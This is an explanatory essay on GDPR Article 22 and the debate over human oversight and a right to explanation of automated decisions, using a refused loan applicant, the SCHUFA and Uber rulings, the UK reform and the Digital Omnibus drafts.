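# Explanation and human oversight of automated decisions: the debate over GDPR Article 22

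## Automated decisions and what Article 22 says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on how organisations may use information about people. The EU adopted it in 2016 as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that computers make about people without real human participation when the consequences for the person are serious. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued about the article ever since, mostly over the protections of having an automated decision explained to the person it concerns and having a human oversee it.

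### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software runs her details through a statistical model, computes a score and rejects her within seconds, without any employee looking at the application. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a similar applicant, who cannot easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time. It is even harder for her to prove that the system discriminates against her by race, sex or age.

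The most obvious thing she may want from the bank is the loan. If the bank has mixed up her records with those of someone who defaulted, she wants them corrected and then a new decision. She may want a reason, so that she can plan her next application or judge whether a complaint is worth making. Some people in her place would settle for an apology. Others would care more about future applicants than about their own loan, and would want the bank to change the system.

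Explanation and human oversight serve these wants differently. An explanation gives her a reason and may expose a wrong entry, but it doesn't reverse the refusal by itself. Human oversight lets someone intervene. An employee can re-examine her case and change the outcome, or a team can monitor how the system treats applicants in general and make changes. She could get an explanation or a reconsideration without the other, since the employee could grant the loan without telling her why her score was low, or the bank could explain the refusal carefully and decline to reconsider it.

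Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. The applicant is the data subject, the person the data and, in this case, the decision are about. A bank that buys its model from a software firm is still the controller for the lending decisions it makes with that model.

How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the kind of software that made it. An older lending program might follow rules written by a programmer, such as refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed a set share of income. An employee can read those rules, and the reason for a refusal is whichever rule the applicant failed. *Slave to the Algorithm?*, by Edwards and Veale, describes how a machine-learned model is built instead. Developers feed a learning algorithm the inputs and known outcomes of past cases.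 For a lender, the inputs might be the income, debts and payment history of former customers, and the outcome whether each of them repaid. The algorithm fits a model to those records, and the bank applies the model to new applicants. Nobody wrote down the model's logic, and developers usually tune such models for accurate prediction, with little regard to whether a person could read them.

Such a model can also repeat old patterns. Edwards and Veale note that if an employer hired few women in the past, a hiring system trained on its records may undervalue female applicants, and a lender's records can have a similar history. Some learned models are easier to understand. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi point out that when a controller fully discloses a simple linear model, one can in principle work out beforehand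 how it will treat a particular case. This becomes harder as models become more complex.

### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject" to any decision based "solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The rule also covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as her finances or reliability. The rule therefore applies only when there is a decision, automation is its only basis, and its effects are serious. The article defines none of these conditions. A refused loan is one of the clearest cases, since Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

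A solely automated decision is one that has legal or similarly significant effects and in which no human has taken a meaningful part. How much participation counts as meaningful is left to court rulings and regulators' guidance, which began with the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017).

The phrase "right not to be subject" is ambiguous. Wachter and colleagues observe that it could be a prohibition, which binds the bank from the start, or a right to object, which has no effect until the applicant uses it. A right to object would not protect an applicant who never learns that software decided her case. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the phrase as a prohibition.

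Article 22(2) lifts the rule in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller;
- EU law or the law of a member state authorises the decision, and that law also lays down suitable measures to protect the data subject;
- the data subject has given her explicit consent.

A bank would normally rely on the contract or on consent, but both raise difficulties. A loan is a contract, but the bank may not need to automate the decision when its staff could make it. Consent can mean little when an applicant has few alternatives. Edwards and Veale describe how people consent to data sharing online by agreeing to policies that they rarely read and cannot negotiate. They argue that such consent validates what the controller does and gives the user little power.

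When the bank relies on the contract or on the applicant's consent, Article 22(3) requires it to take suitable measures to protect her interests. These measures must "at least" let her put her side of the case, challenge the decision and ask for "human intervention on the part of the controller". Edwards and Veale call this arrangement paradoxical, because the safeguards apply exactly where the right in paragraph 1 does not.

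The words "at least" in paragraph 3 make the list a minimum. The human who intervenes acts for the bank, so the provision does not give the applicant an independent tribunal, although she can still complain to a regulator or go to court. Paragraph 3 sets no time limit or standard for the review, and does not specify what the reviewer must know. It also does not cover decisions authorised by statute, for which the statute itself must provide suitable safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is similarly cautious in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which states that the measures "may include" a right to human intervention.

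Under Article 22, human involvement matters both before and after a decision. If an employee takes a meaningful part before the bank decides, the decision is not solely automated, so neither the article nor its safeguards apply. If software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, the applicant can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. A bank can therefore avoid the duty to offer a review by involving a person earlier, which is why it matters so much whether that person's part in the decision is meaningful.

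Under Article 22(4), even where one of the exceptions applies, the controller may not base the decision on the special categories of sensitive data listed in Article 9(1), which include ethnic origin, religious belief, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. This limit does not apply if the data subject has given explicit consent or if there is a substantial public interest with a basis in law, but both cases require suitable safeguards. Edwards and Veale's refused applicant might suspect discrimination based on race, sex or age. Article 9(1) lists race but not sex or age, so she has to turn to equality law for those two.

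This wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union (2026), where the governments of the member states negotiate, keeps paragraph 1 as a right. It also addresses the doubt about contracts by specifying that the fact that a human could make the decision would not in itself stop a controller from automating it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on a final text could start once the European Parliament had settled its own position. For now, Article 22 remains unchanged in the EU. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR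 when it left the EU, has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### Where the word "explanation" appears

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, not in Article 22 itself. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and set out its purposes. Recital 71, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Three match Article 22(3): human intervention, the chance to express a point of view, and the chance to challenge the decision. The recital adds two more: the data subject should receive specific information, and she should be able to get "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The explanation would be the valuable one for the refused applicant, because it concerns the decision about her and not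 the bank's system in general.

The difference in placement matters legally because the articles of an EU regulation are binding, while its recitals help courts and authorities interpret them. The verbs also differ. Under Article 22(3) the controller "shall" implement safeguards, whereas under Recital 71 the safeguards "should" include an explanation. Wachter and colleagues treat the recital as non-binding. Edwards and Veale write that lawyers usually regard recitals as helpful rather than binding, but that this is contested and practice varies between member states. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions themselves. A recital can still guide the interpretation of an open-ended article, and Article 22(3) is open-ended because its list of safeguards begins with "at least". The dispute over whether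 a right to an explanation exists starts from whether one reads Recital 71 as filling in that list or takes the omission from the article as deliberate.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The GDPR's rules on what controllers must tell people are a second possible source for such a right. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same wording. They require the controller to disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling" of the kind described in Article 22(1) and (4). The controller must also provide, "at least in those cases", "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences of such processing for the data subject".

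The three provisions apply at different times. Article 13 covers data that the bank collects from the applicant herself, and the bank must give her the information when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a credit reference agency, and the bank must normally inform her within a month. Article 15 gives her a right of access, which she can invoke at any time, including after the refusal, and the bank must answer her request.

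What the applicant would learn depends on how one reads "the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues use credit scoring to illustrate the possible readings. Before any decision, a lender can describe the types of data the system considers, the purpose of the score, and the score's effect on terms such as the interest rate. After the decision, the lender can repeat that description, but it can also give the applicant her own score, the data that counted in her case and the weight of each item. The three articles use the same wording for information given before and after a decision, and that wording does not settle which of these accounts the bank must give her.

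The phrase "at least in those cases" suggests that information might be due about some systems outside Article 22 too, and Edwards and Veale think Article 15 is arguably free of some of the restrictions on Article 22. Recital 63, however, protects trade secrets and intellectual property. A bank may cite it to withhold details of its model, though the recital adds that this should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

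### The 1995 Directive

Most of these rules predate machine learning in banks. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, contained both parts of the scheme. Under its Article 15, a decision with significant effects could not rest solely on automated data processing. Its Article 12 gave people a right of access that included "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data. Each member state writes its own law to implement a directive, and Edwards and Veale report that some states treated Article 15 as a strict prohibition, while others gave citizens a right to challenge the decision and ask for a human in the process. Even lawyers paid the two articles little attention, and almost nobody litigated them.

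The text is awkward partly because it is old. In the early 1990s, software for consequential decisions more often ran on explicit rules, which could be given in answer to a request for "the logic involved". Edwards and Veale note that the rule-based "expert systems" of that era came with explanation facilities that set a high standard for today's discussion. The GDPR kept "the logic involved" and added the word "meaningful", but by then a lender's model might have no rules that anyone could hand over.

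European law therefore gives the refused applicant a human reviewer in a binding article, an explanation in a recital, and information about the logic involved, though how detailed that information must be is disputed. Would even the fullest explanation the bank can produce be enough to protect her, if she must find the flaw in it and persuade someone to act, all on her own? And if the bank assigns an employee to review her case, can that review be worth anything when nobody, including the employee, can explain why the model gave her a low score?

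## When a decision counts as solely automated

The refused applicant can demand a human reviewer only if Article 22 covers her case. The leading authority is the Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court read Article 22(1) as applying only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automation, and it has serious effects. An online loan refusal with no employee involved meets all three conditions. Most disputes concern systems in which software does nearly all the work and a person or another firm does the rest.

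### Decisions and their effects

Under Recital 71, a "decision" can include a "measure", and the Court in SCHUFA read the term broadly enough to cover acts that affect a person in many different ways. On this reading, a cut to a customer's credit limit is a decision, just as a letter refusing a loan is, even if the bank never announces the cut.

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which regulators still use, give cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country as examples of decisions with legal effects. Each changes what a person is legally entitled to. A refused loan usually doesn't, since nobody has a right to borrow, so it falls under the second category, "similarly significant" effects. The Working Party assesses these by whether the decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether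 it excludes or discriminates against the person. Decisions about access to credit, health care, jobs and education normally qualify.

A targeted advertisement normally does not have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person who sees it. The Working Party gives the example of an online fashion shop that shows its adverts to women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35. The effect could be significant, however, if a person in financial difficulty keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans and may sink further into debt by taking one. Relevant factors include how intrusively the advertiser tracked people and whether it exploited a known vulnerability. A campaign that is trivial for most people can still seriously affect a few, and the advertiser may not know who they are.

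### The clerk who approves every score

The Working Party rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a bank escape Article 22 by having anyone handle the file. A controller cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies the machine's output without actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also tells controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

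Suppose a clerk at the bank reviews the model's scores, and in a year he has confirmed every one. His record alone doesn't show that the decisions were solely automated, because a careful reviewer of an accurate model might also confirm nearly everything. The answer depends on whether he could have decided otherwise and whether he saw enough to know when he should. If his screen shows only the score, or if his manager treats each departure from it as an error, the decision is still solely automated, even if he signs it. Formal authority to overrule the model is weak evidence by itself of human involvement, since reviewers who are free to disagree with a machine often defer to it.

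The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar view in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the old Article 22. The ICO says reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. The last requirement is the most demanding. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used has little basis for reaching a different answer.

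The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The district court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not accept it because Uber had failed to make clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. On the evidence before it, the court could not find that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as solely automated.

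Uber lost because it could not prove what its two reviewers had contributed, even though requiring two reviewers to agree sounds like a stronger safeguard than most banks would offer. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, because it can keep records of who looked at a driver's file, for how long and with what training, while the driver cannot know any of this.

In related rulings the same day, the court also found unannounced automated decisions in Uber's systems for matching drivers to rides and setting fares, and in Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Although a single ride makes little difference to a driver, the court considered the systems' effect on drivers' income significant enough under Article 22.

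### A score that another firm acts on

In SCHUFA, a credit agency calculated the score, and any human involved in the loan decision worked for the lender. The lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and requested the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

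The Court of Justice found that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The calculation was plainly both profiling and automatic. It affected OQ significantly because it led to the lender's refusal.

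The Court's main reason was the gap that SCHUFA's reading would have left. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it, because the agency would have made no decision. The lender would have made one, but it generally could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had arrived at it. The two firms could divide the work so that neither owed the applicant anything useful. (What an agency must disclose once Article 22 does apply was the subject of a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in 2025.)

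This is a large change for suppliers of decision-support systems. A firm that sells fraud scores or tenant ratings can no longer assume that the involvement of a customer's employee keeps its product outside Article 22. That now depends on how customers use the score, which the firm may be unable to see. The Court found "almost all cases" sufficient but set no threshold, so it is unclear whether Article 22 would apply if customers departed from the score in a fifth of cases, or only for borderline applicants.

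It is less clear how far the ruling applies when a bank's own model passes a score to its own clerk. The same worry about circumvention arises, so involving a clerk who draws strongly on the score should arguably not take the decision outside Article 22. But the Court stressed that responsibility and knowledge were split between two companies, which is not the case within one bank. The Working Party's criteria and the Amsterdam rulings are still the safer guide for a bank that uses its own model.

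SCHUFA also had to fit within one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The obvious candidate was a provision on scoring in the German data protection act, but the Court expressed serious doubts about its compatibility with EU law and left the Wiesbaden court to decide. The German government proposed a replacement in February 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the early election of 2025.

### Shortlists and other decisions made in stages

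Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined the wider problem in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), two years before SCHUFA. Many organisations reach a decision through several steps, some automatic and some manual, but Article 22 reads as if there were only one step. Binns and Veale identify five complications, most of which arise in an ordinary hiring process.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software rejects 900 of them, and a manager carefully reads the remaining 100 applications and hires one person. Nobody looked at the 900 rejected applications, and the manager could not have hired any of those applicants. The software therefore made the decision for them, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human made the final choice. For the other 100, the software only did a preliminary sorting, so the same run of the program would fall inside Article 22 for some applicants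 and outside it for others.

This result is defensible, and Recital 71 supports it by giving online recruitment without human intervention as an example. It becomes harder to apply if the software ranks the candidates and rejects nobody. The candidate ranked 600th is formally still in the running, and the manager could open her file, but he stops reading at 20. Whether she has been subject to a solely automated decision then depends on how far down the list the manager tends to read.

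Selective automation is another complication. A bank might give most applicants a proper human review but send one group, perhaps those with very low scores, down a fully automatic route. An auditor looking at the whole process would find plenty of meaningful human involvement. Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect counts as significant because it could be serious or only if it turns out to be. If only actual effects count, the controller cannot know before running the system whether it needs an exception under Article 22(2). If potential effects count, many minor sorting steps fall under the article, because almost any of them could matter to somebody.

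They also warn that focusing on the last step distracts from earlier ones, and they doubt that courts or regulators can derive rules that are clear, fair and consistent across realistic systems. In SCHUFA, the court answered part of one of their questions by confirming that an early step can be the decision. Their doubts about selective automation and potential effects remain unresolved, and the phrase "draws strongly" adds further uncertainty.

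### A prohibition or a right to object

Even when all three conditions hold, the consequences depend on whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that the data subject has to invoke. Luca Tosoni argued in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) that it is a right to be invoked. The text calls it a right and places it in the chapter on data subjects' rights. When EU legislators wanted a prohibition, they wrote one explicitly, as in Article 9 on sensitive data and the provision on automated decisions in the 2016 directive on data protection in policing.

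Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave (2017), in *The Right not to be Subject to Automated Decisions based on Profiling*, read the provision as a prohibition, as did the Working Party. Article 22(2) is good evidence for this view. It lifts the rule when the data subject has given explicit consent, and it would be odd to require her consent to something that was lawful until she objected. The Court of Justice adopted this reading in SCHUFA, describing the rule as a prohibition in principle, which a person does not need to invoke individually.

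Under a prohibition, the bank must establish before the first application arrives that contract, statute or explicit consent covers its system. Each refusal it issues without such a basis is unlawful, even if nobody complains, and a regulator can act on its own initiative. Under a right to object, the bank could automate every decision and arrange human decisions only for applicants who asked. If one applicant in a hundred asked, staff would have to decide only 1% of applications.

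### The incentive to add a human

A bank that finds the exceptions too narrow can instead involve a person meaningfully before it decides. It then does not have to offer a review under Article 22(3), and it can argue that it does not have to explain "the logic involved" either. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties of fairness and accuracy.

Involving a person in the decision is fine if the involvement is real, because the applicant then has from the start the human intervention that Article 22(3) would have given her afterwards. But real involvement requires far more staff than nominal involvement. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, spending two minutes on each file takes about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Spending twenty minutes takes about twenty employees. The two arrangements look identical from outside, and the applicant receives the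 same letter. The two-minute review may also leave her worse off than full automation, which would at least entitle her to ask for a human reviewer after a refusal. Edwards and Veale include these limits on Article 22 among their reasons for doubting that it can serve as a remedy.

Courts and regulators can reduce the incentive by demanding proof, as the Amsterdam court did. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on practical guidance about meaningful human intervention, including time pressure and the design of the reviewer's screen.

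Legislators can also drop the word "solely". The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, covers systems that take or support decisions about people who work through platforms such as Uber. Under the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A platform therefore cannot avoid these rules by describing its software as mere support, although a court may still have to judge whether the human who closed the account actually made the decision.

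### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

In the UK, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the test into the statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, as before.

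The main change is that the UK no longer has a general prohibition, with listed exceptions, on solely automated decisions that use only ordinary personal data. A lender, for example, still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, but it may now rely on its legitimate interests without obtaining explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. Article 22B keeps the prohibition for significant decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless there is either explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. It also prohibits solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis that does not require the controller to carry out the usual balancing exercise.

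Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about significant automated decisions taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards resemble those in Article 22(3) of the EU text, but they apply to all such decisions, whatever their lawful basis, and Article 22C itself contains the duty to inform.

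Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and cases in which an effect does or does not count as similarly significant. They can also use regulations to add to the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

In support of the reform, the government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged useful automation, and that safeguards that always apply protect people better than a restriction with uncertain exceptions. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, objected that the change moves the burden onto individuals, who must notice a bad decision and then challenge it. Critics also disliked the power in Article 22D because a minister could use it to declare minimal review meaningful. A minister could also use it to declare that such review is not meaningful,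 so the power's effect depends largely on who holds office.

In the UK, the refused applicant probably loses more than she gains. She is entitled to be told about the decision and to have a person look at it, but she can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated it. Banks have less incentive to insert a nominal human because full automation has become easier to justify, but they still have some, since a bank that can show meaningful involvement avoids the safeguards in Article 22C. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal order. In a strategy published in June 2025, the ICO promised updated guidance and a statutory code of practice on automated decisions.

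### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 is narrower, but it concerns the same starting point, the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the member states' first draft, reprints the Commission's wording. That wording would replace the right with a rule that a decision with serious effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it meets one of the three existing conditions (contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent). The contract condition, however, would apply regardless of whether the decision could be taken "otherwise than by solely automated means".

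That last phrase would change the meaning of "necessary". On the Working Party's reading, automation is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists, which might be a human decision. The Working Party accepted that volume could make human involvement impractical, as when a firm receives tens of thousands of job applications, but the controller had to show this. Under the Commission's recital 38, the controller would compare automated solutions only with one another and choose the less intrusive where several are equally effective. A lender has to decide on an application before it can make a loan, so if the comparison excludes human decisions, nearly every automated lending decision would count as necessary.

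The Commission justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty. The proposed wording is clearer than the present text in one respect, because "may be based ... only where" restricts the controller whether or not anyone invokes it. But the change would also remove the only sentence in the article that gives the data subject a right against automated decisions as such, and it would describe automation as permitted under conditions. The safeguards of human intervention and contestation would remain.

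Several governments disliked this. The Council's first draft, from February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, welcomed the removal but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

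By April, part of the change was back in a second draft. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, explains this draft in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). According to the note, the new text keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with a few exceptions, but also keeps it in the form of a right. The drafters thus used the language of both sides in the old dispute. The clarification about contracts is in recital 38.

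The third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, keeps the right in paragraph 1 and moves the exceptions into the same paragraph. The safeguards and the limits on sensitive data follow, with little change. The draft requires the processing to be necessary for the contract, whereas the current text requires the decision to be necessary. Read alone, the new wording might help the applicant, since a bank with loan officers can hardly claim that it needs to process her application without them, but Recital 38 rules out that argument.

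For a bank, the Commission's version and the May draft differ less in practice than in tone. Both are meant to free it from having to show that a human could not have made the decision. The Council's version keeps the words that the Court of Justice interpreted in SCHUFA, so the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition is more likely to survive. It also relies on a recital, which cannot override the article it accompanies. Supporters of bolder reform have complained about this use of recitals across the whole package. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council is trimming the legislative changes, expanding the recitals and leaving more interpretive power with the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

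The Presidency defended its restraint in a note of 11 June on the fourth draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that simplification should not lead to substantive revisions of the GDPR's core principles, and that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. The note lists seventeen simplifications the draft would make to the GDPR and the cookie rules, none of which concerns automated decisions.

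Neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft defines "solely" or "meaningful human involvement", so case law would still determine when a decision is solely automated. The Omnibus would make it easier to automate a decision openly, which weakens one motive for adding a nominal human reviewer. But a controller that wants to avoid the safeguards would have the same reason as before to add one.

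Member states' ambassadors were due to approve a text on the Digital Omnibus before the summer, but the item was taken off the agenda and passed to the incoming Irish Presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. The ambassadors discussed an Irish compromise on 7 October without adopting it and agreed a negotiating mandate two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

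In early December 2026 the European Parliament still has no position. Its industry and civil liberties committees have produced a draft report, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so the 2016 wording of Article 22 and the Court's reading of it in SCHUFA will apply for some time yet.

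## Whether European law gives a right to an explanation

If software alone refuses a loan, the applicant can ask the bank for a human reviewer under Article 22(3). For almost nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR, it was unclear whether the applicant could also demand an explanation, and scholars disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point in February 2025, when it held that there is a right to an explanation. Newer EU laws on AI, consumer credit and platform work expressly grant one.

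### What a bank might have to explain, and when

People disagreed partly because they used "explanation" to mean different things. Wachter and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general, which they call "system functionality", from an explanation of a specific decision, such as telling a loan applicant that two missed payments counted most heavily against her.

After the refusal (ex post), the bank can explain either the system or the specific decision. Before it decides (ex ante), they argue, it can explain only the system, because it has not yet made a decision to explain.

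The difference matters to the bank because it can describe its system once, on a web page for all applicants, but to explain its decisions it has to work out reasons for each person who asks, which is difficult with some models.

### The claim that the right exists

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They argue that Article 22 requires safeguards for automated decisions, and that Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which a controller can provide only if a human can understand and articulate the trained model. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, say that an earlier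 version of the paper relied on Recital 71 instead, and presume that Goodman and Flaxman dropped it because recitals cannot impose requirements.

Goodman and Flaxman say that an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. It should show whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant, and which features matter most. They doubt that anyone could explain a large neural network this way.

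Goodman and Flaxman wanted explanations mainly because of discrimination, which is hard to remove by deleting sensitive data because other data, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information as ethnicity. A cautious lender can exclude a group even without such a proxy. They showed this in a simulation with 500 people in each dataset, where everyone had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that chance was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all of them, because it had fewer records about them, which made its estimates less certain. A refused applicant could check her whole file and find no errors.

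The paper's legal argument did not establish whether the controller must explain individual decisions or only the model. It also relied on Articles 13 and 14 without addressing the fact that a bank usually has to provide the information those articles require before it makes a decision.

### The argument for a limited "right to be informed"

Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works. They concluded that there is no right to an explanation of specific decisions in the safeguards of Article 22, the notification duties of Articles 13 and 14, or the right of access in Article 15.

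They begin their argument about Article 22 by noting that Recital 71, the only place that mentions an explanation, is not binding. They see no ambiguity in the minimum safeguards of Article 22(3) for the recital to resolve. They add that a regulator should not fine a bank for breaching a duty that no binding text clearly states. They accept that a court could later interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation.

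The drafting history gives some support to the view that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. The Commission's 2012 proposal did not include one. In 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed a binding provision that required human assessment, "including an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment". The provision would also have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The Council's 2014 draft moved the explanation into a recital, and the final text did the same. Wachter and colleagues infer that the legislators deliberately made the explanation non-binding.

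In their view, Articles 13 and 14 do not give a right to an explanation of a particular decision, because the bank must normally provide this information before it decides, when it can describe only the system. These articles also do not refer to the safeguards in Article 22(3), so the text gives no basis for combining them with that provision, as Goodman and Flaxman did.

Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because the applicant can use her right of access after the bank refuses her. Wachter and colleagues concede that the wording alone does not rule out a right to explanations of specific decisions, but they give several reasons to doubt that it exists. They argue that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so it should require the same information. It refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests a forecast, and the German version refers to intended consequences. If the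 legislators had wanted the bank to explain "the decision reached", they could have used those words, as they did in Recital 71.

They also point to practice under the 1995 Directive. In France and the UK, controllers had to disclose the factors they considered, but not the exact weight of each. German law gave people a right to an explanation of unfavourable automated decisions, separate from the right of access to the "logical structure" of the processing. The separate right would have been unnecessary if access to the logic already included an explanation of the decision. German courts also protected SCHUFA's scoring formula, including its weights and comparison groups, as a trade secret.

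The argument from "envisaged" is the weakest of these, because the word describes the consequences of the processing and not "the logic involved", which is a separate item in the sentence. A bank can explain how it used an applicant's data last week and also tell her how the score may affect her next year. The comparison with earlier national law is better evidence of what lawyers expected in 2016, although the GDPR replaced that law partly to strengthen people's rights.

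In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, written with Chris Russell later in 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt repeated that no legally binding right to explanation existed. They proposed that controllers instead tell people what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

### "Meaningful information" as an explanation

Selbst and Powles thought that both sides had neglected the most important words in the GDPR. Articles 13 to 15 give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which in their view is a right to an explanation, whether or not it is called one. They pointed out that Wachter and colleagues describe the "right to be informed" as a limited right to an explanation of system functionality. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper nevertheless denies that a right to explanation exists, and Selbst and Powles feared that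 companies would cite it in court to avoid giving any meaningful information.

They argue that the information has to be meaningful to the applicant, who presumably has no technical training, and that this depends on what it enables her to do, such as contesting the refusal. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, which includes judging whether she has a case for discrimination. They do not want the law to prescribe a method of explanation, such as listing the main factors, because that could rule out complex models that a bank can usefully explain in another way. However, they accept that controllers cannot lawfully use a technology that cannot meet the legal standard.

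They also reject the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same data always produce the same result, and the same rules decide every case. A full explanation of the model, together with the applicant's data, therefore explains her score. The timing objection fails for a similar reason, because the bank can run her data through the model and see the result before it issues a decision.

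This is correct for a full account of a model, but nobody in the debate claimed that the GDPR requires one. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history without explaining why it refused her. Selbst and Powles would say that such a description is not meaningful. They give a similar answer about average effects, arguing that knowing which factors usually matter most may help a typical applicant but tell an unusual one nothing. Their case therefore depends less on determinism than on their view that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who asks for it.

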